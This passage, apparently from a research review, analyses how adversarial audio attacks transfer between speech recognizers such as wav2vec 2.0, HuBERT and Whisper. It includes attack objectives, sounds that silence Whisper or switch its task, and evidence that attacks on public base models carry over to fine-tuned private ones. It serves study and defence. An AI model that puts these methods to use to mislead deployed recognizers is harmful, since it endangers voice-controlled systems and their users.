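| 1 hour | 8% | 3% | 4% | 5% |

All four proxies come from the same pretrained model, so pretraining can't account for the differences between them. The researchers conclude that accurate recognizers make better proxies. Alternatively, a proxy trained on more of the victims' transcripts may learn more of what the victims learned. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the proxies trained on more transcripts were also more accurate.

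Attacks can transfer much better in one direction than the other. Perturbations made on a recognizer pretrained on Common Voice scored only 8% to 12% against the other pretrained recognizers, while perturbations made on other models scored up to 57% against it. This recognizer was less accurate than the others and was pretrained on different recordings, and either difference could explain why it was a poor proxy.

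More pretraining data also improved transfer. Olivier and colleagues compared the two wav2vec 2.0 Large models as proxies for attacking other types of model. The proxy pretrained on 60,000 hours of audio scored 13 to 22 percentage points higher than the one pretrained on 960 hours on all four HuBERT and data2vec models. The HuBERT models were pretrained on the same 60,000 hours, so some of that gain could come from shared recordings. But the data2vec models were pretrained on only the 960 hours, and the 60,000-hour proxy still scored 13 and 19 points higher on them.

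HuBERT Large was the best proxy by a wide margin. Its attacks scored between 56% and 84% on characters against the wav2vec 2.0, data2vec and HuBERT X-Large models trained on the full set of transcripts. On whole words, they scored 55% against HuBERT X-Large and 39% against the wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 60,000 hours of audio. Attacks from the best wav2vec 2.0 Base proxy transferred no words to any other type of model, even where they scored 25% to 40% on characters. Character scores in that range can mean that some letters matched the target without forming recognizable words.

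*Hearing the Unspoken* found the opposite order. Its researchers suggest that wav2vec 2.0's task of telling the right sound unit from wrong ones produces features that other models can more easily share, but they say they haven't tested this definitively. Their attack was untargeted, so the best proxy may depend on the type of attack.

Transfer also depends on how the attacker computes the perturbation. Olivier and colleagues left dropout on in the proxy. Dropout, which developers normally use only in training, turns off a random share of a network's units at each step, here typically 10%. The perturbation then has to work on thousands of slightly different versions of the proxy, so it can't depend heavily on any one unit. For the one recording they show, the attack without dropout succeeded faster on the proxy but no longer transferred, even to a pretrained victim. They also report that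 dropout doesn't make attacks transfer between conventional recognizers, so it seems to help only when the models already have enough in common.

### The feature-overlap argument

To explain these results, Olivier and colleagues start from an idea that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2019. Training data contain many patterns that help a model make correct predictions but are easy to disturb. An attacker misleads the model by disturbing them, and the same perturbation misleads any other model that relies on the same patterns. The argument about speech then has four steps:

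1. Two models trained separately never learn exactly the same patterns, because training involves chance. Their features overlap only in part.
2. A precise target requires the attacker to control many features at once. English has about 170,000 words, so there are roughly 10²⁶ possible sequences of five words, while a typical image classifier in these studies has ten possible answers.
3. Learning to transcribe leaves a model a lot of choice. Speech is redundant, and people can follow it even with most frequencies removed, so one recognizer may rely on low frequencies where another relies on high ones.
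4. Learning to predict hidden audio leaves less choice, because the model must capture whatever helps to reconstruct the sound. Models trained this way should therefore end up with more features in common.

By slightly increasing the share of features that two models have in common, pretraining could turn near-zero targeted transfer into frequent transfer while changing untargeted transfer much less. As an invented example, say a target sentence depends on 50 features, and a second model shares each one with a probability of 90%. If the features are independent and all of them must be shared, the attack transfers 0.9⁵⁰ of the time, or about once in 200 attempts. If the probability rises to 99%, the attack transfers 61% of the time. An untargeted attack that depends on a single feature would improve only from 90% to 99%.

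### Two tests of the second step

Olivier and colleagues tested whether attacks with more precise targets transfer less, first on images and then on speech. For images, they used CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary targeted attack tries to make a classifier rank one wrong label first, but theirs specified the top k labels in order. With k = 3, for example, the attack might try to make the classifier rank "car" first, "bird" second and "frog" third for a picture of an aeroplane. They created the perturbations on ResNet18, tested them on the larger ResNet50, and measured the share of the k positions that held the intended label.

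With k = 1, more than 30% of the attacks transferred. As k rose, the score fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing, although the attack still scored over 95% on the proxy. This fits the argument, but there is a simpler explanation. The researchers divided the target probability among the k labels at random, so some neighbouring labels were nearly tied. A tiny difference between the two networks is enough to swap the order of such labels, however many features the networks share.

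For speech, the researchers trained five small Conformers, which combine a Transformer with convolutional layers, on 100 hours of LibriSpeech without any pretraining. The five recognizers differed only in their random seed. The attack only had to add the word "But" to the start of the correct transcript. At an SNR of 30 dB, it worked on the proxy at least 96% of the time and transferred to the other four recognizers 18% of the time on average, ranging from 11% to 28% across the 20 pairs. The researchers excluded recordings that already began with "But", so few of these successes can be due to chance.

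They contrast this with the 0% that Abdullah and colleagues measured for whole sentences. But those attacks were on DeepSpeech, a different kind of recognizer, and there was no whole-sentence attack on the Conformers. The digit experiments by Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues are better evidence because they varied the length of the output while keeping the design the same. Transfer fell steeply as the output got longer.

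So the second step has reasonable support. But neither of the two new tests used a model with self-supervised pretraining, so they provide no evidence for or against the fourth step, which is supposed to explain the transfer.

### Do pretrained speech models learn the same features?

Olivier and colleagues offered the fourth step as a plausible argument. They did not measure feature overlap, which they expected would be difficult. Other researchers have compared the internal representations of pretrained speech models for different reasons. In *Speech Representation Analysis based on Inter- and Intra-Model Similarities*, El Kheir, Ali and Chowdhury (2024) passed several hours of speech through wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT and compared each layer's output for more than 700,000 short frames.

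They first looked for matching pairs of neurons, one from each model. A neuron here is a single number in a layer's output, and two neurons match if they rise and fall together. They found few matches, then tried to reproduce each neuron in one model with a weighted sum of the neurons in a layer of the other, which worked well. The two models seem to hold much of the same information but distribute it differently among their neurons. Their lower layers were the most alike, and their final layers were very different.

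The mismatch between single neurons is no obstacle to transfer. A small piece of algebra in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) shows why. Let φ(x) be a network's internal representation of a recording x, and let its output be w · φ(x), where w is a fixed list of weights. Now build a second network by rotating the representation with a matrix Q and rotating the weights to match. Its output is

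(Qw) · (Qφ(x)) = w · φ(x)

which is identical for every possible recording. A perturbation added to the sound therefore affects both networks in exactly the same way, even though no two neurons need match. If the attacker could add a vector δ directly to the internal representation, the effects would be w · δ in one network and (Qw) · δ in the other, and these may have nothing to do with each other. For audio attacks, what matters is whether two models respond alike to changes in the sound, so comparisons that ignore such rotations are more relevant than comparisons of single neurons.

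*Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans* (2024) also supports the finding about lower layers. It reports that the convolutional layers of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and data2vec produce something close to an ordinary spectrogram, while their final layers resemble almost nothing else in the comparison. Many recognizers start from a spectrogram, so overlap near the input is easy to explain without pretraining. But a targeted attack also has to control the output text, and pretrained models differ most in their final layers. Fine-tuning may make those layers more similar, because it changes the upper layers most and trains all the models to produce the same letters.

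Researchers disagree about how much the pretraining task matters. *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chung, Belinkov and Glass, 2020) compared nine models pretrained on LibriSpeech using three types of task. Two models with the same task were always more alike than two with different tasks, even if the second pair shared an architecture. *Phone and speaker spatial organization in self-supervised speech representations* (2023) came to a similar conclusion. If that holds for newer models, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT should overlap less than two models of the same type, and attacks should transfer less well between them. The results only partly fit this. Attacks made on HuBERT Large transfer best to HuBERT X-Large, but they also score 72% on a wav2vec 2.0 model. Attacks made on one wav2vec 2.0 proxy score higher than that on another only if both proxies come from the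 same pretrained model.

*Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (Huo and Dunbar, 2025) may help to resolve this. Huo and Dunbar gave HuBERT the kind of task used for wav2vec 2.0, changed nothing else, and measured how closely each layer's output tracked the identity of the speech sound, the word and the speaker. The change of task made almost no difference, but the number of times the developers had sorted the model's own features into new clusters and trained again did matter. After a second round of training, the final layers held more information about words and speech sounds and less about the speaker, and a third round continued the trend for words and speakers. A wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as long as both HuBERT rounds together still resembled a first-round HuBERT. Huo and Dunbar tested only Base-sized models.

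Repeated rounds of training make HuBERT discard information about the speaker, and HuBERT Large, which learned from the labels of an already refined model, is the best proxy of all. This fits poorly with one version of the feature-overlap argument, in which Olivier and colleagues write that predicting hidden audio requires a network to learn "as many features as possible". HuBERT Large may be a good proxy because its features have narrowed to those that matter for words, which any accurate recognizer must also use.

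The poor transfer from unpretrained proxies is also evidence against the idea that pretrained models learn nearly every useful feature. If they did, they would share the unpretrained models' useful features, and perturbations that exploit those features should transfer. But attacks from unpretrained proxies scored only 2% to 3%. The pretrained models may have these features but give them little weight after fine-tuning. In that case, though, the number of features a model has learned would be a poor predictor of which attacks will work on it.

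These comparisons also don't show whether two pretrained recognizers are more alike than two trained from scratch, which is the most important missing evidence for the argument. High similarity alone proves little, because networks can look alike due to their shared architecture before they have learned anything. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models, networks with random parameters scored 0.864 on a common similarity measure, while trained ones scored 0.612.

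Work on text models offers a way to test the idea directly. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) starts from the same hypothesis, that attacks transfer more often between models with similar representations. To measure similarity at a given input, it lists the other inputs that each model places closest, then divides the number on both lists by the number on at least one. If one model places clips 3, 8 and 12 closest to a given clip and the other places 3, 8 and 20 closest, they share two of four clips, a similarity of 0.5. Olivier and colleagues have already measured targeted transfer between 13 speech models, so anyone with those models could check whether attacks transfer best between the most similar ones.

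Another approach is to test whether models rely on the same parts of a sound. Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me*, studied 13 audio classifiers, all fine-tuned from larger pretrained models. For each recording, they searched for a minimal set of frequencies that was enough for one classifier to keep its original answer, then played only those frequencies to the others. For music genres, the other classifiers gave the same answer about 26% of the time.

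Classifiers built on the same type of pretrained model did not clearly agree more often. For example, Kelly and Chockler combined the frequencies that marked recordings as fake and added them to real speech. Of three fake-speech detectors based on wav2vec 2.0, two then called about half of the real recordings fake, and the third called none of them fake. These classifiers don't transcribe speech, and Kelly and Chockler leave the link to adversarial attacks for future work. Still, models that share a type of pretraining can evidently rely on quite different parts of the sound after fine-tuning.

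### Does the perturbation matter more than the models?

Chen and colleagues argue instead that transfer depends less on how similar the models are than on how robust the perturbation is to small disturbances. In their view, earlier attacks failed because they were too closely fitted to one version of DeepSpeech. The results for individual phrases from their own noise-trained attack on DeepSpeech are hard to explain by similarity. Of the 92 recordings for "turn off the light" that worked on the proxy, 87 also worked on Microsoft's speech service, which was probably built quite differently, but none worked on two later versions of DeepSpeech. For "open the website", 30 of 69 worked on Microsoft's service and none on the later versions.

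Chen and colleagues also noticed that timing affects transfer. A gradient attack can fit a word into a stretch of audio too short for anyone to say it. In one of their examples, the proxy recognized "weather" in about 120 milliseconds. The sound in such a short stretch has little in common with real speech, so another model is unlikely to recognize the word there. When they used a two-second clip as the carrier, the letters were spaced more naturally than in a four-second clip, and the recordings transferred better.

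The two explanations are compatible. Olivier and colleagues' attack needed dropout, which also makes a perturbation robust. Without dropout, nothing transferred even between pretrained models. With dropout but without pretraining, targeted transfer remained near zero. At 30 dB, both dropout and pretraining seem necessary. Chen and colleagues' perturbations were much louder, so they could contain a rough imitation of the spoken phrase that any good recognizer might pick up, however it was trained.

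Jin and colleagues built this kind of imitation into their attack deliberately. To the usual loss on DeepSpeech 2, their method, Acoustic Representation Optimization, adds

β [1 − cos(E(x + δ), E(xₜ))]

where xₜ is a real recording of the target sentence, E is a layer of a pretrained speech model, cos is the cosine similarity and β sets the weight of the new term. The team added it to three existing attacks and counted how often more than half the characters in the victim's transcript were wrong.

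| Attack | Alibaba | iFlytek | Whisper-large-v3 | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 12.5% → 38.5% | 26% → 62% | 29.5% → 60% | 8.8 → 8.8 dB |
| Yakura–Sakuma | 22% → 40.5% | 36.5% → 64.5% | 38.5% → 60% | 7.6 → 8.1 dB |
| FAAG | 5% → 27.5% | 20.5% → 41% | 10.5% → 42% | 15.0 → 13.1 dB |

The first two attacks did not get louder, so the extra errors must come from the shape of the perturbation. This result is therefore better controlled than most in this field, although the perturbations are easily audible and the scores measure only untargeted success. FAAG, a faster variant of the gradient attack, did get louder, so some of its gain may come from loudness.

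Low layers worked better, although Jin and colleagues had expected high layers to help most because those capture more about words and meaning. They now think that low layers represent basic acoustic patterns that all recognizers use, while high layers depend on how each model was trained. This agrees with the similarity studies. Neither DeepSpeech 2 nor Whisper had self-supervised pretraining, so the overlap behind this result isn't special to self-supervised models, and the pretrained model served only as a good description of what speech sounds like.

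*Beyond Waveform Robustness* changes the features of the speech directly. The attack computes WavLM's features for a recording, alters them by up to 10% of their overall size to mislead the small version of Whisper, and turns them back into sound with a network called a vocoder. The resulting recordings raised the WER of a HuBERT recognizer to 40% and that of a wav2vec 2.0 recognizer to 42%. As with AudioShield, SNR doesn't apply, and rebuilding the sound may itself cause errors. The main comparison doesn't measure those errors, because it includes no recordings rebuilt from unaltered features. If most of the effect comes from the altered features, an untargeted attack made through self-supervised features can transfer from a recognizer without self-supervised pretraining to recognizers that have it.

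## Do attacks transfer between Whisper models?

OpenAI's Whisper models help separate the effects of shared architecture and recordings from those of self-supervised pretraining. They come in several sizes that share an architecture and most of their training audio, but none had self-supervised pretraining. If a shared model family or shared data were enough, attacks should transfer easily from one Whisper model to another.

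### How Whisper differs from wav2vec 2.0

OpenAI trained Whisper on about 680,000 hours of audio paired with text, including 438,000 hours in English. The multilingual version comes in five sizes, from tiny (39 million parameters) to large (1.55 billion). The four smaller sizes also have English-only versions, trained on the English data.

Whisper's encoder processes a log-mel spectrogram of up to 30 seconds of sound. A second network, the decoder, then generates tokens, usually words or parts of words, each depending on the sound and the previous tokens. Recognizers based on wav2vec 2.0 instead label every frame with a letter.

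Some tokens are instructions that don't correspond to any sound. The decoder begins with special tokens for the start of the transcript, the language and the task, which is either transcription or translation into English. It stops when it produces an end-of-text token. An attacker can therefore change the whole output by influencing the choice of one of these tokens.

In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) used a fixed sound before French speech to override the medium model's assigned task. The model wrote English even though it was instructed to transcribe. A quiet 0.64-second sound worked on about 43% of recordings, and a very loud five-second sound worked on about 98%. The output for each recording switched to English almost completely or not at all. They attacked only the medium model, so their results don't show whether the attack transfers to other Whisper models.

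### Direct attacks work on every size

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, attacked nine Whisper models with full access to each. They used 75 LibriSpeech recordings for untargeted attacks and 17 for targeted ones. The target text was always "OK Google, browse to evil.com", and only an exact match counted as a success.

The standard Carlini–Wagner attack had trouble because Whisper's first token was particularly hard to change. Olivier and Raj therefore gave that token double weight. For a target of n tokens with losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, they minimised

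(2ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / (n + 1)

plus the usual penalty for loudness. The change probably helps because later tokens depend on earlier ones. Once the decoder has written "OK", "Google" becomes a more likely continuation.

These are the results for the multilingual models:

| Model | WER, clean | WER, white noise at 0 dB | WER, untargeted attack at 40 dB | Exact targeted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
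| Tiny | 5.8% | 93% | 96% | 14 of 17 |
| Base | 3.4% | 78% | 80% | 13 of 17 |
| Small | 2.0% | 52% | 62% | 9 of 17 |
| Medium | 1.5% | 37% | 39% | 11 of 17 |
| Large | 1.6% | 33% | 34% | 14 of 17 |

The perturbation at 40 dB has a ten-thousandth of the power of the white noise, yet it causes at least as many errors at every model size. Whisper's large training set doesn't seem to help against such attacks, since a Transformer trained only on LibriSpeech had a WER of 63% under the same attack, almost the same as Whisper small.

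With only 17 recordings, the targeted results show no reliable trend with model size. The larger multilingual models did need louder perturbations, with an average SNR of 27 dB for large and 37 dB for tiny. Olivier and Raj say they counted only successes above 30 dB, but that can't be right for the large and medium models, whose averages are below 30 dB.

The multilingual models also have to detect the language, and Olivier and Raj trained one universal perturbation to make the medium model detect Serbian. The perturbation was very quiet, at almost 40 dB, but it raised the WER by 20 to 40 percentage points. Olivier and Raj did not test whether any of their perturbations transferred to another model.

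### A short sound that silences Whisper

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for a sound that makes Whisper stop before it writes a word. They searched for the sound a that maximises

Σⱼ log P(first token = end of text | a ⊕ xⱼ)

where xⱼ is a training recording and a ⊕ xⱼ is the same recording with the sound placed in front of it. The sound lasts 0.64 seconds, so the attacker has to choose 10,240 numbers. Each may be at most 0.02, where 1 is full volume. Raina and colleagues expect the result to sound like static. The speech itself remains unchanged.

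They trained a separate sound for each of eight models, the multilingual and English-only versions of tiny, base, small and medium. On about 2,900 new LibriSpeech recordings, each sound silenced the model it was trained on 97.8% to 99.7% of the time. A random sound in the same position silenced none, a noise baseline that many other attacks lack. The attack failed mostly on long recordings, and even those transcripts lost much of their text.

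The sounds also worked on TED talks, BBC broadcasts and volunteer recordings, with success rates of at least 92%. Raina and colleagues checked that this was not simply because Whisper's built-in test for the absence of speech classified the recordings as silence.

When the task changed from transcribing English to translating other languages into English, the same sounds often failed:

| Model | English transcription | French translation | German translation | Russian translation | Korean translation |
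|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 99.6% | 99.9% | 94.6% | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| Base | 99.5% | 73.1% | 70.0% | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Small | 98.7% | 53.4% | 59.1% | 39.2% | 65.7% |
| Medium | 97.8% | 10.5% | 50.7% | 21.7% | 15.5% |

Raina and colleagues suggest that the attack works less well on languages further from English. The figures support this only weakly, since the small model was easiest to silence in Korean and the medium model hardest in French. The comparison also changes both the spoken language and the task, so either could explain the difference. Whether a sound works can depend on details of the input and instructions, even when the model's parameters stay the same.

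### No transfer between sizes

Raina and colleagues then tested the sound made for the multilingual tiny model on base, small and medium, and the sound made for medium on the three smaller models. The success rate was 0.0% in all six tests, and the average transcript was as long as it was without an attack.

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, found the same with the English-only tiny and small models. Their sounds were a quarter as loud and silenced the models they were made for on 80% and 95% of recordings, respectively. Neither sound silenced the other model on any recording, and the other model's WER barely changed. An easier attack, which only had to make the model stop within its first few tokens, did not transfer either. Wong and Shen ran most of their experiments only once.

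Raina and colleagues attribute the failure to the end-of-text token having no real sound. To choose a token, the decoder produces a vector q and picks the token whose stored vector w gives the highest w · q. A word such as "zoo" sounds the same whichever model transcribes it, so its stored vector should have similar neighbours in every model. But the end-of-text token's nearest neighbours include "Male" and "Pro" in the tiny model, and "Everyone" and "Something" in the medium one.

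To test this, they listed each token's similarity to all tokens that begin with a letter or digit, and measured how much that list differed between two models:

s(r) = ‖ρ₁(r) − ρ₂(r)‖

where ρ₁(r) and ρ₂(r) are the lists for token r in the two models. They expect a shared silencing sound to exist if s for the end-of-text token is at most two standard deviations above the average for ordinary tokens. Their averages and standard deviations give the following limits for the pairs they tested:

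| Pair of multilingual models | s for end of text | Limit | Measured transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny and base | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Tiny and small | 4.6 | 7.9 | 0% |
| Tiny and medium | 4.2 | 10.2 | 0% in both directions |
| Base and medium | 9.4 | 11.5 | 0% |
| Small and medium | 3.5 | 6.2 | 0% |

Four of the five pairs are within the limit, so by this rule they should share a silencing sound, but nothing transferred. The rule might still be right if shared sounds exist but training on a single model doesn't find them. Training on several models at once is a better test of this.

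### One sound for several models

Raina and colleagues tried this with the English-only models. They trained each sound three times from different random starting points and kept the version that worked on the most models.

| Models used in training | Tiny | Base | Small | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, base | 99% | about 0% | – | – |
| Tiny, base, small | 98% | 99% | 0% | – |
| All four | 95% | 0% | 0% | 98% |

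One sound can therefore silence two models, but no sound silenced three. When training started from a sound already trained to silence one model, instead of a random sound, the result still worked only on that model.

These results also contradict the rule. One sound silenced both tiny and base, although their s of 12.1 is well above the limit of 6.3. Another pair, tiny and medium, also shared a sound, with an s of 9.1 and a limit of 5.9. Base and medium are the one English-only pair within the limit, but no sound in these experiments silenced both. One problem may be that the stored vectors reflect meaning as well as sound. In three of the four multilingual models, for example, "girl" is among the nearest neighbours of "boy", although the two words sound nothing alike.

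Chance also seems to matter. Training on tiny and base together did not produce a sound that worked on both, but training on tiny, base and small did. A more thorough search might therefore find sounds that silence three or four models.

Even so, a sound that works on the two models it was jointly trained on is not an example of transfer. Raina and colleagues report no test of such a sound on a Whisper model left out of the training. Such a test would be the closest equivalent to the main experiment by Olivier and colleagues.

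### Some attacks do reach other Whisper models

Untargeted attacks can transfer between Whisper sizes. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* tested speech rebuilt from WavLM features that had been altered to mislead Whisper small. The word error rate rose to 53% on Whisper large, compared with 75% on Whisper small. Conventional perturbations made on Whisper small transferred less well.

Rebuilding the sound explains little of this effect, at least on Whisper small. When the objective left out the part that misleads the recognizer, the model's WER on the rebuilt speech was 6.6%, compared with 4.8% on the original recordings. Ten volunteers who transcribed the attacked audio had a WER of 5.5%, so the speech remained easy to understand.

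Targeted attacks can also transfer to Whisper from models outside its family. Fang and colleagues used four small convolutional and Conformer recognizers as proxies. Their attack succeeded with all ten commands on Whisper base, small, medium, large, large-v2 and large-v3, though a command counted as a success if just one recording worked. The average SNR was 18 dB for base and about 24 dB for large, so the larger model picked up quieter commands. Fang and colleagues suspect that more accurate recognizers are better at extracting faint speech features.

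The synthetic voice in that attack contains real speech that every recognizer can pick up, whereas nothing in ordinary speech would lead two models to learn the same sound for "end of text". So the basic idea behind Raina and colleagues' explanation is plausible, even though their measure doesn't predict which models can share a sound. Jin and colleagues' untargeted low-layer attack also transferred to Whisper-large-v3.

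*SoundBreak* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks on models that combine sound, video and text, and also tested Whisper large-v2. It found that Whisper responded mainly to the size of the perturbation, and that attacks succeeded over 97% of the time under severe distortion, so those successes are weak evidence of transfer.

### Is a shared model family enough?

The multilingual Whisper models share their training data, architecture and vocabulary, yet a silencing attack that almost always works on one can fail completely on another, so these similarities are not enough to ensure transfer. Difference in size alone doesn't explain the failures. Whisper base has only about twice as many parameters as Whisper tiny, and attacks transferred easily from HuBERT Large to HuBERT X-Large, where the increase is greater. A shared model family isn't necessary either, since Fang and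 colleagues transferred attacks to Whisper without using it as a proxy.

Being universal doesn't fully explain the silencing sound's failure either. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, a universal perturbation made on wav2vec 2.0 had a modest but clear effect on HuBERT, raising its WER from 2% to an average of 8.5%.

These results don't establish that self-supervised pretraining makes the difference. The HuBERT experiment targeted ordinary sentences and used two proxies with dropout. The silencing attack targeted a token with no sound, usually with one proxy and, as far as Raina and colleagues describe it, without dropout. A fair comparison would use one or two Whisper models, with dropout on, to make quiet perturbations that target ordinary sentences, then test them on the other sizes. Such results are hard to find in published work. Olivier and Raj released their attacked recordings, so a first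 test would only need to run them through other Whisper models.

The different sizes of Whisper also have separately trained parameters. Untargeted attacks transfer much more readily between Whisper models that start from the same parameters, as Nafez and colleagues found with fine-tuned versions of the medium model.

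## Does a fine-tuned recognizer inherit attacks made on its public base model?

Most organisations that build a speech recognizer start with a public base model such as Whisper or wav2vec 2.0, fine-tune it (train it further) on their own recordings, and keep the result private. An attacker can't inspect the private model but can download the same base model and use it as the proxy.

In most of the cases above, the proxy and the victim were trained separately, but here the victim is fine-tuned from the proxy's weights. The two models are identical before fine-tuning, so any perturbation that fools one fools the other. How many of these attacks still work on the victim depends on how much fine-tuning reduces that transfer.

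A rough calculation shows what would have to change. Let g be the gradient of the base model's loss with respect to the recording, and g′ the gradient of the fine-tuned model's loss. The attacker moves every number in the recording up or down by a small amount ε, following the sign of g. The victim's loss then rises by about

ε Σ g′ᵢ · sign(gᵢ)

If the two gradients are equal, no other perturbation limited to ε per number would raise the loss more. Suppose instead that all the entries have the same size and the signs agree for 75% of them. A quarter of the changes then lower the loss, so overall it rises half as much. With 50% agreement, as in two unrelated models, the effects cancel. Fine-tuning therefore protects a model only if it changes how the loss responds to tiny changes in the sound, and a model can learn to transcribe Polish better without that.

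### Attacking a shared encoder

The simplest case is a victim that uses the public encoder without changing it. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning*. They used SUPERB, a benchmark in which one frozen encoder supplies features for many speech tasks and each task has its own small model on top. They covered nine tasks, including transcription, keyword spotting, speaker identification and emotion recognition.

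Their attacker has the encoder but doesn't know the task. As in Olivier and Raj's attack on the pretrained wav2vec 2.0 Base model, the attacker pushes the encoder's features, here averaged over its layers, as far as possible from their normal values, in the hope that whatever sits on top will fail. These are the WERs for transcription, on recordings that the recognizers transcribed perfectly before the attack:

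| Victim's encoder | Perturbation made on the same encoder | Perturbation made on the other encoder | Random noise of similar strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 19.2% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| HuBERT | 26.8% | 1.9% | 0.05% |

The attack is about 3.5 times as damaging with the right encoder for wav2vec 2.0, and 14 times for HuBERT. The noise baseline is measured on the victim, so the design of the perturbation almost certainly causes the errors. The attack affected other tasks unevenly. With wav2vec 2.0, the accuracy of a model that identifies what a speaker wants fell from 100% to 56%, while speaker verification fell only to 92%.

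The perturbations were hard to hear. Five listeners were asked which of two recordings, one clean and one attacked, matched a third. They were right 106 times out of 180 (59%), which is probably a little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Olivier and Raj tested attacks on fine-tuned models. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the word error rate reached 96% for the version fine-tuned on 960 hours of transcribed speech and 82% for the one fine-tuned on 100 hours, compared with 10% for the separately pretrained Large model. More training on transcripts therefore doesn't guarantee more protection. Because of this vulnerability, they warned in 2022 against building private recognizers on public speech models.

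### Are the inherited weights to blame?

A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, and the two also share an architecture and pretraining data. To isolate the effect of the weights, one needs to compare the fine-tuned model with a victim that has the same architecture and task but was trained from random weights. Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020) made that comparison for image classifiers in *Renofeation*.

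Researchers attacked a public image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tried the altered images on models for five other tasks, such as telling dog breeds or flowers apart. When developers had retrained only the last layer, the attack succeeded on 86% to 96% of the images that the model had classified correctly. When they had fine-tuned all the weights, it succeeded on 14% to 89%. For models trained from random weights, it succeeded on 3% to 7%.

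The models trained from random weights were also less accurate, which complicates the comparison. On photographs of human actions, for instance, they got 52% right, while the fine-tuned model got 77%. To address this, Chin and colleagues trained another model from random weights to imitate the base model's features, adding some random noise so that it wouldn't copy them too closely. They report that its accuracy was close to the fine-tuned model's and its resistance to attacks was close to that of models trained from scratch. Inherited weights therefore seem to be the main reason that attacks on the base model transfer to the fine-tuned one, rather than its higher accuracy.

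Chin and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often the further a fine-tuned model had moved from its base, whether they measured that distance in weights or in features. The attack worked on 89% of the dog images and 14% of the flower images. ImageNet already contains many dog breeds, so fine-tuning for dogs probably changes the model less.

In other work on images, *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) also found that adversarial images transferred better between a pretrained model and one fine-tuned from it than between two networks trained independently. It adds that an attacker could publish a pretrained model and wait for others to build on it.

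An attack can also work on a model built on a public one without being inherited from it. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) tested attacks made with public image-and-text models and found that attacks made with a proxy whose architecture differed from the victim's sometimes did more harm than those made with a matching one. The paper suggests that these models have similar weaknesses because they share the task of matching images to text.

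*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) is the most systematic comparison of this kind. They trained 60 detectors of faked face images, combining six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. With the other factors held fixed, sharing the exact architecture raised attack success by 22 percentage points under one attack. Under a second attack, built to survive small rotations and shifts, sharing the kind of pretraining added 21 points and sharing the training data added 19. Detectors with the same architecture and pretraining start from the same weights, but these comparisons take one factor at a time, so they don't isolate the effect of sharing those weights.

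Mamede and colleagues also show how much the choice of proxy matters. The average attack succeeded 7% or 20% of the time, depending on the method. Choosing the best proxy and method for each image raised this to 64%, even when no proxy shared the victim's architecture or its full set of faked training images. That is an upper bound, since a real attacker wouldn't know in advance which version would work. Knowing the victim's base model removes much of this guesswork.

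### How much damage survives fine-tuning?

Nafez and colleagues ran a much larger test of whether fine-tuned speech recognizers inherit attacks. They started with four public base models: Whisper medium, Whisper large-v3-turbo, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 Large model, and MMS 1B, which belongs to a family that covers more than 1,000 languages. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, using about 30 hours of Common Voice speech per copy, which gave twelve models to attack.

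The attacker has full access to the base model and never queries the victim. For each recording, the attacker takes 50 gradient steps to raise the base model's loss on the correct transcript, then plays the result to the victim unchanged. Any wrong transcript will do. To keep the SNR at 27 dB or more, no number in the perturbation may exceed

√(P / 501)

where P is the average power of the speech.

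On average, the victim models' WER rose from 16.4% on clean speech to 92.6% under attack, and their CER rose from 4.3% to 48.3%. The Polish version of Whisper large-v3-turbo was the least affected, but its WER still rose from 9.6% to 68.4%, or about two errors for every three words.

Comparing this damage with the damage to the base model shows how much carries over. For Polish on Whisper medium, the attack raised the WER as follows:

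- base model: from 15.3% to 118.1%, a rise of 102.8 points
- fine-tuned model: from 9.6% to 86.7%, a rise of 77.1 points

So 77.1/102.8, or 75%, of the damage survived fine-tuning. The same calculation for all twelve victims gives:

| Base model | Polish | Portuguese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large (multilingual) | 89% | 103% | 91% |
| MMS 1B | 82% | 55% | 71% |
| Whisper medium | 75% | 57% | 68% |
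| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 51% | 45% | 67% |

Attacks made on the base models did nearly as much damage to the fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 models, except the Portuguese one, which suffered slightly more than its base. They did about half as much damage to the fine-tuned Whisper large-v3-turbo as to its base.

These shares are only a rough guide, because WER has no upper limit. An attacked Whisper model often falls into a loop or writes fluent text unrelated to the recording, and every extra word counts as an error. One Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late was transcribed as a subtitle credit thanking viewers for watching. Such output can push the base model's WER far above 100% and make the surviving share look small. The order of the models stays the same for Polish when the shares are calculated from character errors instead, at 86% for wav2vec 2.0, 70% for MMS, 56% for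 Whisper medium and 41% for the turbo model.

Nafez and colleagues describe the attack as almost as strong as one with full access to the victim. The damage is severe, but they don't report a direct attack on the ordinarily fine-tuned models, so their comparison is really with the base models.

### Hours of training, ordinary noise and other base models

Thirty hours is a small amount of fine-tuning, so Nafez and colleagues also trained Whisper medium and wav2vec 2.0 on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech. The clean WER improved steadily, but the WER under attack fell by only four or five points between 30 and 1,000 hours, to about 82%.

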